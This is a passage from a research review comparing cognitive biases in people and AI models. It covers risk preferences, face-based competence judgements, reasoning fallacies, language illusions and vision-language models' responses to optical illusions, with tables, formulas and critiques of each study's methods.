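To explain the split, Bini and colleagues suggest that human ratings in post-training make models' preferences more human-like, and that more data and computing power help models work out correct probabilities. They tested neither conjecture. The table compares what these conjectures and two other explanations predict will happen as models become larger and newer.

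| Explanation | Preferences | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Models copy typical human answers in text | More human-like | More human-like |
| Models copy the answers that text endorses | More human-like, if text endorses human choices | More rational, if text corrects the error |
| Raters reward answers they agree with | More human-like | Depends on whether raters notice errors |
| More data and computing power improve calculation | No clear prediction | More rational |
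| Attention pattern or tokenizer causes the bias | No reason for opposite trends | No reason for opposite trends |

Models that are better at predicting human text make fewer of the errors that people make about probability, whereas simple inheritance would lead them to make more. One possible reason is that human text also contains corrections of these errors. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, point out that models tend to reproduce the most frequent patterns in their training data. Writing about the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely, usually explains why it is wrong. There is no such agreement about how much risk a person should take. If this explains the split between beliefs and risk preferences, models should do worse on belief questions whose correct answers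 rarely appear in print.

Human ratings are a plausible source of human-like preferences, but all twelve models, including the older ones, were trained on human feedback. The difference between generations therefore can't come from whether a model had this training, although it might come from the amount or quality. A better test would compare a pretrained model with the assistant made from it. If ratings are responsible, the assistant should show more human-like preferences.

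The network's design is the least promising explanation for the split, because the causal mask and the tokenizer work the same way whether a question concerns a preference or a probability. Llama 3 8B and 70B also have similar architectures and training data and differ mainly in scale. Design could still affect individual biases, for instance by making an anchor's effect depend on its position in the prompt.

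Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested more directly how readily models copy human behaviour. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. Some prompts reported that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, implying that people valued Tenits more. The models then chose between a safe amount in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. They chose the safe amount more often when it was in the currency people preferred, though this tendency was weaker when choosing it would halve their expected winnings.

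In other prompts, people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This choice doesn't show a liking for Tenits, since 12 is more money than 11, but the models still favoured Tenits. They copied the choice without accounting for the difference in amount.

In another experiment, each prompt contained the abstract of one scientific paper on loss aversion. The papers estimated that people weigh losses 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07 times as heavily as gains. The models showed more loss aversion when the paper reported a higher estimate, even though the papers treated loss aversion as a bias. However, the prompt also included an instruction to use only the information provided, which may have encouraged copying.

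Bini and colleagues saw something similar without that instruction. They gave models a summary of the main human biases about risk and told them to avoid these mistakes. Compared with asking the models to act as rational investors, this lowered the share of rational answers by 29 percentage points and raised the share of human-like ones by 20. Models could in principle inherit biases in the same way from psychology papers in their training data that describe those biases. But both experiments changed only the prompt, so neither shows what models learned in pretraining.

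### When the bias is larger in models than in people

People judge character from faces quickly and confidently, but these judgements have little or no basis in fact. Lehr and colleagues tested whether models do the same, using computer-generated faces that earlier researchers had altered to look more or less competent to people. When shown two versions of a face and asked to choose the more competent or the more incompetent person, GPT-4o made the choice expected from human ratings 88% of the time. The figure was 94% for GPT-5, 96% for Gemini 3 Flash and 89% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, all newer models.

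For people, Lehr and colleagues estimated a rate of only 63%. The people in the earlier study had not compared pairs of faces but rated single ones from 1 to 9, so the researchers converted the ratings with a method based on Thurstone's law of comparative judgement. In its usual form, the law gives the probability of choosing the first face as

P = Φ((m₁ − m₂) ÷ (s√2)),

where m₁ and m₂ are the average ratings of the two faces, s is the standard deviation of the ratings, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose two faces differ by one point on average. If s is 2.2, the formula gives 63%, and if s is 0.6, it gives 88%. The same average difference could therefore produce both figures if GPT-4o's answers simply varied less than people's. Lehr and colleagues also leave open how much of the gap comes from stronger bias and how much from more uniform answers.

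Uniformity probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because people and GPT-4o also responded differently as the faces became more distinct. When two faces were fairly similar, people made the expected choice 60% of the time and GPT-4o 70%. For the most different pairs, the human rate rose only to 64%, while GPT-4o's rose to 98%. People often rated the faces with the most "competent" features as less competent than more moderate ones, whereas GPT-4o rated the extreme faces highest. Some newer models were closer to people in this respect. Claude's rate of expected choices fell from 96% for moderately different pairs to 92.5% for the most different ones.

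The bias also affected recommendations. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were asked whom to hire as a university president, whose startup to fund or who should manage a retirement portfolio. GPT-4o chose the person with the more competent-looking face 75% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 97% of the time. The prompts included an instruction to rely on instinct when uncertain, so the rates might be lower in ordinary use.

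Lehr and colleagues think the models most likely learned the bias from text, because writers who judge people by their faces also describe them accordingly. Labelled photographs are another possible source. The models are less likely to have memorised the test pictures, because GPT-4o couldn't identify the faces, and when it judged which of two monkeys was more trustworthy, it chose the one people had rated as nicer 66% of the time. The competent-looking faces also tend to look more masculine, so the models may partly be applying a gender stereotype. Any of these sources would make the bias an inherited error.

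Lehr and colleagues also suggest that the bias may look larger in models because people understate their prejudices in experiments. If so, the models' responses would be closer to what people really think than the human ratings are.

### The same questions in English, Hebrew and Russian

If models inherit biases from text, their biases might differ between languages in the same way as those of the people who write in those languages. Grander and colleagues gave three questions to 169 people, each in one of three languages, and to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two questions tested the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. One asked whether "yes" or "no" is more common, and the other whether R, or its equivalent, appears more often as the first or the third letter of a word. The remaining question asked which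 passengers an airline agent should check to make sure everyone follows a passport rule. The usual mistake is to look only for cases that fit the rule.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Question | Language | People | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | English | 28 | 3 | 19 | 34 |
| | Hebrew | 67 | 84 | 100 | 98 |
| | Russian | 19 | 92 | 100 | 30 |
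| Position of R | English | 24 | 59 | 72 | 95 |
| | Hebrew | 24 | 71 | 72 | 100 |
| | Russian | 36 | 94 | 43 | 70 |
| Passport rule | English | 19 | 84 | 93 | 100 |
| | Hebrew | 29 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| | Russian | 49 | 45 | 100 | 100 |

On the first question, the models resembled people in English, where nearly everyone did badly, and in Hebrew, where most did well. In Russian, however, GPT-4o and Claude were nearly always right while most people were wrong. The correct answer in Russian was "yes", but by a small margin. In the text collections that Grander and colleagues used, "yes" was about 1.25 times as common as "no" in Russian, while "no" was about 13 times as common as "yes" in English. The Russian question therefore had a different correct answer from the English one and was a closer call.

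Inheritance explains the results on the question about R even less well. People's accuracy changed little between languages, but GPT-4o did best in Russian and Claude did worst in it. If both models had copied the mistake from Russian text, they should have done similarly badly in Russian, unless their training data were very different. The models also differed on the passport question, which only GPT-4o had trouble with in Russian.

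These results don't rule out inheritance either, because changing the language changes more than the human errors in the text. Models are usually trained on far less Hebrew and Russian than English. The tokenizer also divides words differently in each language, which could affect answers to a question about letters. Each question had only one wording per language, so a small difference in translation could have shifted all of a model's answers to that question. Unlike the people, the models were also told to ignore any knowledge of well-known puzzles.

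## Do people and models make the same mistakes in reasoning?

Many reasoning problems have an answer that follows from the information given, so mistakes are easier to identify than in questions about risk or character. Language models have often made the same reasoning mistakes as people, but this has mostly been true of models of intermediate ability. Weaker models tend to make different mistakes, and the strongest avoid many of the human ones.

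### Trick questions

The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of short puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, gave models 150 new puzzles of this kind. In one, a patch of moss doubles in size every day and covers a rock after 264 days. GPT-3 said the moss would cover half the rock after 132 days. The right answer is 263 days, because the moss doubles on the last day.

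They also wrote 50 semantic illusions, which are questions with a false assumption that people tend to overlook. The classic example is "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people answer two, although the ark was Noah's.

Early models such as GPT-1 mostly gave wrong answers, but not the tempting ones. GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer to 86.7% of the puzzles and 72% of the illusions. ChatGPT got 79.5% of all 200 items right, and GPT-4 got 97%.

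GPT-3 answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately, so a lack of knowledge does not explain its errors on the illusions. On puzzles like the one about moss, it was right 98% of the time once the researchers removed the word "doubles". But without that word, halving the number of days is presumably correct, so GPT-3 may have halved the days in both versions, regardless of the doubling.

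Hagendorff and Fabi suggest that GPT-3 failed on the illusions because writers rarely answer a question by rejecting its premise, which left few examples in the training text. If so, the errors came from the data but were not inherited human errors.

ChatGPT did much worse in another test from the same year. Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, asked it trivia questions that described, for example, the cartoon dog Snoopy as a cat or a mouse, and told it to say "wrong" if a question contained an error. ChatGPT did so for 13% of the close substitutes, such as the cat, and 17% of the more distant ones, such as the mouse. People also notice distant substitutes more often, but the difference in ChatGPT was no longer significant after the researchers removed items that had appeared as examples in earlier papers. ChatGPT therefore missed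 more than 80% of the false assumptions, while it fell for only 16% of Hagendorff and Fabi's illusions. Differences in the questions or the instructions could explain the gap.

### Sentences that mislead readers

Linguists use the term "language illusions" for sentences that seem acceptable until the reader works out what they mean. "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine but makes no coherent comparison. Most people take "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" to mean that every head injury needs attention, but it literally means that even the most trivial one can be ignored.

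Zhang, Gibson and Davis (2023), in *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?*, tested BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-3 on both of these illusions and a third, which occurs in sentences like "The hunter who no villager trusted will ever shoot a bear". The word "ever" is ungrammatical there because "no" is in the wrong place to allow it. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the whole sentence and to a key word in it. A model that shares an illusion should assign a higher probability to the misleading sentence than to a plainly unacceptable one.

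No model did this consistently for all three illusions. On the key-word measure, all four models shared the illusion about the hunter, but they also accepted "ever" when "never" replaced "no", a change that doesn't fool people. The models didn't reliably follow the literal meaning either. When the researchers added another "not" to sentences like the one about head injuries, the models preferred the implausible versions to the plausible ones.

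*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) instead gave people and 31 models the same comprehension questions. Four of the seven sentence types were garden-path sentences, which lead the reader to a wrong first interpretation. One example was "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". The question was whether the man hunted the deer, and the correct answer was "no". The table shows the percentage of correct answers for people and three of the models, with GPT-5 set to reason only briefly.

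| Sentence type | People | GPT-5 | Llama 90B | Qwen 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden path (average of four types) | 26 | 47 | 33 | 45 |
| "Too trivial to be ignored" | 28 | 83 | 43 | 51 |
| Clauses nested inside clauses | 32 | 98 | 88 | 52 |
| Two easily confused nouns | 37 | 100 | 93 | 52 |

With more reasoning, GPT-5 got about 89% right overall. The smallest Qwen model scored close to 50% throughout, as it would by guessing. Amouyal and colleagues also tested each sentence in an easier form. They found that only models of middling ability usually did worse on the hard form, as people do, because weak models did badly on both forms and strong ones did well on both.

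The human scores are low partly because of the test conditions. People saw one word at a time, for less than half a second each, and had five seconds to answer before it counted as wrong. The models had the whole sentence available. Sentence structure also doesn't explain all the errors, because people did poorly even on the easier forms. They got 13% right on sentences like the one about the deer, and only 19% on versions like "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted". They probably assumed that the man was hunting the deer, which is a reasonable guess.

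Models could inherit some language errors directly. People sometimes write "the key to the cabinets are" because the nearby plural distracts them, and such slips end up in training text. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) raises the possibility that models show this error only because they learned it from text, but it also finds that the models' predictions did not fully match human reading times. Misreadings are harder to inherit because they leave fewer traces in writing than grammatical slips.

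### Logic and everyday causes

People also find it hard to judge an argument's logic separately from its content, a tendency psychologists call a content effect. Consider "All penguins are birds, and some birds cannot fly, so some penguins cannot fly". The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow. The flaw is easier to see in "All carrots are plants, and some plants are poisonous, so some carrots are poisonous", which has the same form. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues found the effect in models too. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites other work in which models given a choice of conclusions favoured the plausible ones, whether or not those conclusions followed from the premises.

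In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) looked for content effects in everyday situations. They gave 142 people and 46 models short scenarios, each with a blank and two possible answers. The 433 items covered eleven categories, such as changes in an object's state and directions relative to a person. Some items required choosing the outcome of an event, and others its cause.

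People answered correctly 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%. The small Gemma 4 12B matched people best, though it scored only 61%. Its preference for the right answer, averaged within each category and question format, correlated at 0.89 with human accuracy. This shows that people and the model found the same kinds of problem hard. They agreed less on individual problems. In a later set of scenarios that differed only in the object mentioned, the correlation was 0.40.

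In one pair of items, Ali turns on the stove and the reader has to say whether some soup gets warmer or colder. When the soup is on the stove, both people and models correctly choose "warmer". When it is on the table, the expected answer is "colder", but both often choose "warmer". People do much better when they are given the outcome and asked where the soup was. Told that Ali turned on the stove and the soup got colder, they correctly infer that the soup was on the table. They evidently know that a stove doesn't heat soup across the room, but they don't always use this knowledge.

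People's answers also change with the food. With coffee on the table, 79% chose "colder", but with stew, fewer than 1% did. People often drink coffee at a table and cook stew on a stove, so the word may suggest where the heat is. Some of these answers are defensible, because readers aren't told that the food starts out hot and may assume that the stove is mentioned for a reason.

Carelessness doesn't fully explain the human errors. People in a second group tended to repeat their wrong answers when they saw the same problems later in the session, and some wrote justifications for those answers.

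The most accurate models avoided mistakes that people often made, so they resembled people less. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that this is because post-training taught the models to form abstractions better suited to the task, not because the models rely less on patterns, but they had no access to the models' internal workings. DeepSeek-R1 still resembled people somewhat, in that it wrote longer reasoning on the problems that people more often got wrong. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that the model also reasoned for much longer about sentences like the one about Russia, which people read more slowly than ordinary ones.

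### Which parts of a model produce human-like answers?

Studdiford and Lupyan then examined the open models' attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within each layer, though their abstract refers to "neurons". They wanted to know whether human-like answers depended more on heads that respond to the logical relation in a problem or on heads that respond to its content.

Take a problem in which a painting is north of Ali, who then turns around. Replacing "north" with "south" changes the correct answer, while replacing the painting with a mountain should make no difference. The researchers wrote three variants of each kind for every problem. They ran the model on the original problem, but swapped in the output that one head had produced for a variant. The effect of the swap is

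Δ = D(original) − D(original with the swap),

where D is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. Suppose D is normally 4. If it falls to 3.5 when the head's output comes from the "south" variant and to 1 when it comes from the "mountain" variant, the effects are 0.5 and 3. This head is content-sensitive, because the irrelevant change matters more. A head with the opposite pattern is abstraction-sensitive.

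The activity of the content-sensitive heads predicted human accuracy better than that of the abstraction-sensitive heads. Switching off increasing numbers of content-sensitive heads quickly weakened the match between Gemma's answers and people's. Switching off abstraction-sensitive heads weakened it less than switching off random heads did. The pattern held on average across 15 models.

These experiments show that the content-sensitive heads matter for human-like answers. But removing them also reduced accuracy more than removing other heads did, so the model may have become less human-like partly because it was working less well in general. The content-sensitive heads also tend to be in earlier layers, where damage can affect everything that follows, while the random heads used for comparison could come from any layer.

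The models had some ability to reason abstractly. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an earlier study that found content-independent reasoning mechanisms in language models, though these were entangled with the models' knowledge of the world. This resembles the human results on the soup, where people had the relevant knowledge but did not always apply it.

The experiments also do not show that the models inherited these errors. Training text contains many correct descriptions of stew heating on a stove. A model that relies too heavily on this association could get the problem wrong without having read the same mistake. People may have learned the association from cooking, in which case people and models would make the same error after learning from similar situations.

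### Errors rebuilt as short programs

A question with two possible answers can be answered wrongly in only one way, so puzzles with many possible wrong answers can show more about how an error arose. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The human answers came from a dataset of more than 1,700 people.

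The researchers started from a program that solves the puzzle correctly. They had a language model change up to eight lines to make the program produce a particular wrong answer, and kept only the programs that did so when run. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red. The most frequent wrong answer matched the output of a program that coloured the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two examples but fails for the third.

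This method reproduced 49% of the human errors and 51% to 63% of each model's errors. The programs that reproduced errors tended to be simpler than the correct ones. On puzzles with solutions written by people, the programs for human errors were 19% shorter than the originals. The editing method itself tends to shorten programs, but only by 5% when the researchers applied it to correct answers as a control.

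The models also simplified, and did so more when they were less accurate. The table compares their programs with the controls. The last column gives the share of errors in which the right operation depended on the wrong feature, as in the example of the rightmost shape.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Extra shortening (%) | Wrong feature (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 25 | 29 | 43 |
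| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51 | 23 | 49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72 | 19 | 62 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81 | 12 | 64 |

People got about 60% right on a single attempt. Using the wrong feature was also their most common error, at 45%. LeGris and colleagues suggest that both people and models settle for a good-enough rule when finding a better one would take more effort. The three GPT-OSS results support this for models, because the same network simplified less when it reasoned more.

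LeGris and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors by the operations in the programs. Their measure was the AUC, which here is the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen human error as more likely to be human than a randomly chosen model error from the same puzzle. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With all models combined, the AUC was 0.65–0.69. It was 0.68–0.77 for the two settings less accurate than people and 0.57–0.63 for the two more accurate ones, which was not reliably better than guessing.

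The stronger models' errors were hard to distinguish from human ones, but they were not necessarily the same. The classifiers used only rough counts of operations. The analysis covered only the 56 puzzles on which people and all the models had made errors, and it left out errors that the method could not reproduce. Across 400 puzzles, people and models often failed on different ones. The correlation between their success rates was 0.30–0.34, compared with 0.49–0.82 between models.

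People and models also differed in their response to the order of the examples. Of people's wrong rules that fitted some of the examples, 41% fitted only the first one or more and 17% fitted only the last one or more. People may have formed a rule early and stopped checking it. Only GPT-OSS at high effort showed a similar pattern, with 36% and 22%. The other model settings didn't consistently favour the first examples. Puzzle design alone doesn't easily explain this difference. Designers may put simpler examples first, which would make them easier for a wrong rule to fit, but the models were given the same puzzles. A causal mask gives early tokens more influence, but that was not enough to produce a clear order effect here.

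### Do stronger models make more human-like errors?

Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, tested 38 models on problems designed to produce human fallacies. They used the erotetic theory of reasoning, which holds that people keep several possibilities in mind and discard some too early when new information seems to favour one.

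For example, suppose either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. We then learn that Sally has a king. In an earlier experiment, 60% of people concluded that Mary has an ace. But Sally could have a king even if only the second possibility is true. The theory predicts this mistake because the king matches the first possibility and draws attention away from the second.

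Richardson and colleagues generated 383 problems with a program based on the theory and gave them unfamiliar settings, such as an alchemist's laboratory. For each model they calculated

fallacy rate = wrong answers the theory predicts ÷ all wrong answers.

This rate tended to be higher for models that rank higher on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The tendency was moderate, with a rank correlation of 0.36. The models' overall accuracy, which averaged 41%, had no relation to their ranking. This may be because any conclusion that followed from the premises counted as correct, so a weak model could presumably score by restating a premise.

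Reversing the premises turned between 20% and 88% of each model's fallacies into correct answers, and the effect was significant for most models. Premise order also affects people's reasoning. By contrast, most models in the ARC study showed no consistent preference for the first examples. The difference may come from the task, since reordering premises differs from checking which examples a rule fits.

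Richardson and colleagues' rising fallacy rate and Studdiford and Lupyan's finding that the most accurate models resembled people less can both be true, because the two studies measured different things. Suppose people usually fail 40 of 100 problems. A middling model also fails 40, including 24 that people fail. A stronger model fails only 10, including 9 that people fail. The share of errors that look human rises from 60% to 90%, while the number of human failures that the model repeats falls from 24 to 9. The stronger model is therefore more human-like by Richardson and colleagues' measure and less so by Studdiford and Lupyan's.

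This shows that the findings are compatible, but not that one general pattern explains both. In Richardson and colleagues' data, unlike in this example, stronger models did not make fewer errors overall. The researchers also did not test people on the new problems, so they counted an error as "human-like" if the theory predicted it. The ARC results agree with theirs, since the errors of the more accurate models were harder to tell from people's. But the trick-question results do not, since by Hagendorff and Fabi's figures about 93% of GPT-3's wrong answers were the tempting ones, compared with at most 54% of ChatGPT's. The human-like share of errors can therefore fall as models improve, perhaps because training teaches them to avoid a familiar trap but leaves other mistakes.

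Richardson and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the rise they found. Stronger models may have trained on more human reasoning that contains fallacies, or human ratings in post-training may have made the models' reasoning more alike. The errors would be inherited in the first case, and also in the second if the raters rewarded the same fallacies. But stronger models may also handle complicated premises better, so they make fewer random errors and fail mainly where a shortcut gives the wrong answer. This would raise the fallacy rate even if the models had not learned the fallacies from people.

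## Do vision models see optical illusions as people do?

Optical illusions make people misjudge images in predictable ways. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length seem to differ because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has arrowheads pointing inwards. The impression persists after people measure the lines. Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, often give the same answers as people about such figures.

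These models have two main parts. A vision encoder converts the image into numbers, and a language model uses those numbers and the question to write an answer. An illusory answer could arise in at least three ways. The arrowheads could distort how the model represents the lines, as they presumably do in human vision. The model could recognise a famous figure and repeat a description of it from its training text. Or it could have learned a general rule from people's descriptions of how things look, such as that a grey patch looks lighter on a dark background, and apply that rule to a new image.

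Researchers can test these explanations by changing the misleading parts of the image, such as the arrowheads.

| Source of the illusory answer | Misleading parts reversed | Misleading parts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | Answer reverses | Illusion disappears |
| Recognition of a famous figure | Answer may stay the same | Answer may stay the same |
| Learned descriptions | Answer reverses | Illusion disappears |

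Changing the image can therefore reveal that a model has recognized a familiar illusion, but it can't separate the effects of visual processing from those of learned descriptions. To separate them, researchers have to look inside the model or study networks that never learned from descriptions.

Recognition and learned descriptions both depend on human text, but that text need not contain an error. A web page may correctly say that the two lines in an illusion look different but are equal. A model that repeats this about lines that really do differ makes a mistake that was not in the text.

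### One image, eight questions

Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, drew 300 new images of 25 well-known illusions. Each illusion had a normal, a reversed and a control version, with four drawings of each that varied in colour, size and position. In the reversed Müller-Lyer figure, the arrowheads change places, so the other line looks longer. The control has no arrowheads. Thirteen of the illusions, including the Müller-Lyer, involved a choice between two sides. The other 12 had yes-or-no questions, such as whether some lines look parallel. For these, the reversed version was another form of the illusion with the same expected answer.

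Watanabe asked about every image in eight ways. The neutral version asked which line looks longer. Of four other versions, one first warned the model not to be fooled by appearances, and the other three told it that the figure was an illusion, what kind of illusion it was, or what it was called. A sixth correctly told it that the lines were the same length, then asked which looked longer "even so". A seventh falsely told it that the line the illusion makes look shorter was slightly longer. Only the remaining version asked which line was actually longer.

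Two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, answered with and without the option to reason first, which Anthropic calls "thinking". Each question had three wordings, and each wording was asked 16 times. This gave 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 = 115,200 answers for each model with thinking on or off, and 460,800 in total.

Simply counting illusion answers would be misleading, because a model may just prefer the word "top". For the two-sided illusions, Watanabe therefore calculated

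D = illusion side ÷ (illusion side + other side),

which ignores answers of "same" and combines the normal and reversed images. Suppose two models answer questions about 100 normal images, in which the top line looks longer, and 100 reversed images, in which the bottom line does. The table shows how often each model answers "top", "bottom" and "same".

| | Normal images | Reversed images | D |
|---|---|---|---|
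| Model that prefers "top" | 80, 0, 20 | 80, 0, 20 | 80 ÷ 160 = 0.50 |
| Model that follows the arrowheads | 70, 10, 20 | 20, 60, 20 | 130 ÷ 160 = 0.81 |

The model that prefers "top" gives the illusion answer for 80 of the 100 normal images, but its D is 0.5, the same as for random choices. For the yes-or-no illusions, Watanabe subtracted the share of illusion answers on the control images from the share on the normal and reversed images. Watanabe counted an effect as following the image if its 95% confidence interval was entirely above 0.5 for D or entirely above 0 for this difference.

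| | Haiku | Haiku, thinking | Sonnet | Sonnet, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion answers when asked for the physical fact (%) | 13 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Illusion answers about appearance, after hearing the truth (%) | 71 | 81 | 89 | 87 |
| Average D, after hearing the truth | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Effects that followed the image, out of 25 | 6 | 14 | 13 | 16 |

The models gave almost no illusion answers when asked about the physical fact, but gave them again when asked about appearance. The warning reduced these answers, especially when the models could reason first, but telling the models the truth or that the figure was an illusion did not. Haiku without thinking gave many illusion answers, but its D shows that they hardly depended on which side the illusion favoured. Sonnet, by contrast, always chose the side the arrowheads favoured when it named a side in the Müller-Lyer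 figure.

For five figures, the models gave the illusion answer even when shown control images. The Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern are static designs that seem to move, and the Fraser spiral is a set of circles that looks like a spiral. The controls for these three lacked the features that cause the effect, but the models still gave the illusion answer for 94–100% of them. In the Kanizsa triangle, notched discs at the corners make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. When the notches faced outwards, the models still reported a triangle 90–100% of the time. The models probably gave these answers because they recognised the figures.

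The remaining figure was the rotating snakes, a pattern of coloured rings that seem to turn. The models' answers also described the control as turning. But when Sonnet could reason first, 99% of its answers to the neutral question gave the direction predicted by the order of light and dark. Haiku's choice of direction did not depend on this order. A model may therefore recognise a figure and still use its details to answer.

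The illusion images could also outweigh a false statement. When Sonnet named a side on the control images, it agreed with the false statement 84% of the time. When it named a side on the illusion images, it contradicted the statement and followed the illusion 81–87% of the time.

The study had no human participants. Watanabe took the direction of each illusion from earlier research, but some of the new drawings may affect people differently. Both models came from one developer. The phrase "even so" may also have made them more likely to name a side.

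Watanabe also acknowledges that the models may have learned how people describe such figures. D can't rule this out, because a model that had learned a rule about arrowheads would also apply it to the reversed figure. In the two-sided illusions, the two sides were always physically equal, so a model could also answer correctly about the physical facts by recognising an illusion and recalling that its parts are equal. Only the control images had real differences, of 10% in length, size or shade.

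### Figures that only resemble illusions

One way to test for this kind of recall is to put a real difference into a familiar figure. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) does this for ten illusions. For example, the Müller-Lyer lines have very different lengths, and an ordinary duck replaces the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. Ullman calls these images "illusion-illusions" because a model may mistake them for illusions.

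Of the eight models tested, the three leading ones (GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini) treated most of these images as illusions. When Ullman added the words "in the following visual illusion" to the question, these three treated all or nearly all of the images as illusions. The other five models did poorly on every kind of image, so their answers provide little evidence about illusions.

Ullman concludes that the leading models were probably matching the images to similar ones from their training rather than seeing them as people do. However, Ullman was the only person to score the answers and tested no human participants, saying the differences were obvious. The three leading models also described some plain control images as illusions, which resemblance to a famous illusion doesn't easily explain.

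Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, asked models and 52 people how an image appeared and, separately, what it was actually like. Some images were look-alikes of illusions. In one, based on the Ebbinghaus illusion, a red circle that would seem bigger because of the black circles around it really was bigger. The table shows how often both answers were correct. The human figures use the most common answer for each image. The models' figures for the look-alikes cover only illusions that the model had answered correctly in their genuine form.

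| Images | People (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Claude 3.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine illusions | 62.5 | 75.0 | 60.7 |
| Look-alikes with a real difference | 100 | 14.3 | 0 |
| The same look-alikes without the misleading parts | 100 | 52.4 | 11.8 |

On the genuine illusions, GPT-4o seemed to understand the images better than people did. On the look-alikes, both models usually answered that one circle appeared bigger but that the two were actually the same size. This is the textbook explanation of the illusion, but it is wrong for these images. GPT-4o did considerably better when the surrounding circles were removed, so mistaking the images for the familiar illusion probably explains many of its errors. It explains less about Claude 3.5, which usually failed to report the real size difference even without the surrounding circles.

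Newer models have the same problem to different degrees. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, tested 15 models on 27 illusions. They gradually changed each image so that the correct answer reversed, for instance from "the same size" to "different sizes", and made the same changes to control images. Models had to answer both a question such as "Are they the same?" and its opposite correctly. Sun and colleagues then calculated

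R = drop in accuracy on illusions ÷ drop in accuracy on controls.

GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 4.5% on the illusions and from 96.6% to 52.2% on the controls. The ratio of these drops, R, was 1.97 (87.3 ÷ 44.3). The model had trouble with the changes in the controls, but much more when they appeared in a familiar illusion. R was 1.01 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.13 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which did badly on the changed images with or without an illusion.

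Sun and colleagues also collected human judgements for some of the images, to find how large a change people reliably notice. Most models failed on the altered illusions before the change reached that size.

In another experiment, Sun and colleagues told the models to ignore prior knowledge and rely on what was visible. On the size illusions they had changed, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 2% to 66%, so it could detect the differences, but on the original illusions its accuracy fell from 98% to 14%. Sun and colleagues interpret this as an all-or-nothing switch between memory and visual analysis.

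With the same instruction, GPT-5 still answered correctly for all the control images that showed equal shapes without misleading surroundings. This suggests that the illusions may also have affected its visual judgement once it stopped relying on memory. Another possibility is that it took the instruction as a request to describe how the shapes looked. The questions only asked whether the shapes were equal, so the answers don't show whether GPT-5 erred in the same direction as people.

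People also outperform models on larger collections of images, though some of these comparisons tested only a few people. *IllusionBench+* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) averages the scores of just two human evaluators. They got 92.3% of the true-or-false questions right, while GPT-4o, the best model, got 80.6%. On 19 edited versions of classic illusions, the evaluators made no mistakes and GPT-4o scored 50%, the score expected from guessing. Two people are too few to estimate how well people do in general, but the result for the edited illusions agrees with that from Shinozaki and colleagues' 52 participants.

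Some questions about illusions can be answered without the image. *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026) reports that people scored 93.3% on average, at least 24 percentage points above every model. Yet a model with its vision disabled answered 88% of the questions on motion illusions correctly. Clues in the wording or test questions in the training data may explain this.

These collections mostly test whether a model understands an illusion, not whether the illusion fools it. A person can explain the Müller-Lyer illusion and still see the lines as unequal. Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, asked models about 650 confusing photographs, including why they were confusing. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 61.4%. A wrong answer could mean that the photograph fooled the model as it fools people, or that the model failed to make sense of the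 scene.

### Images that models are unlikely to know

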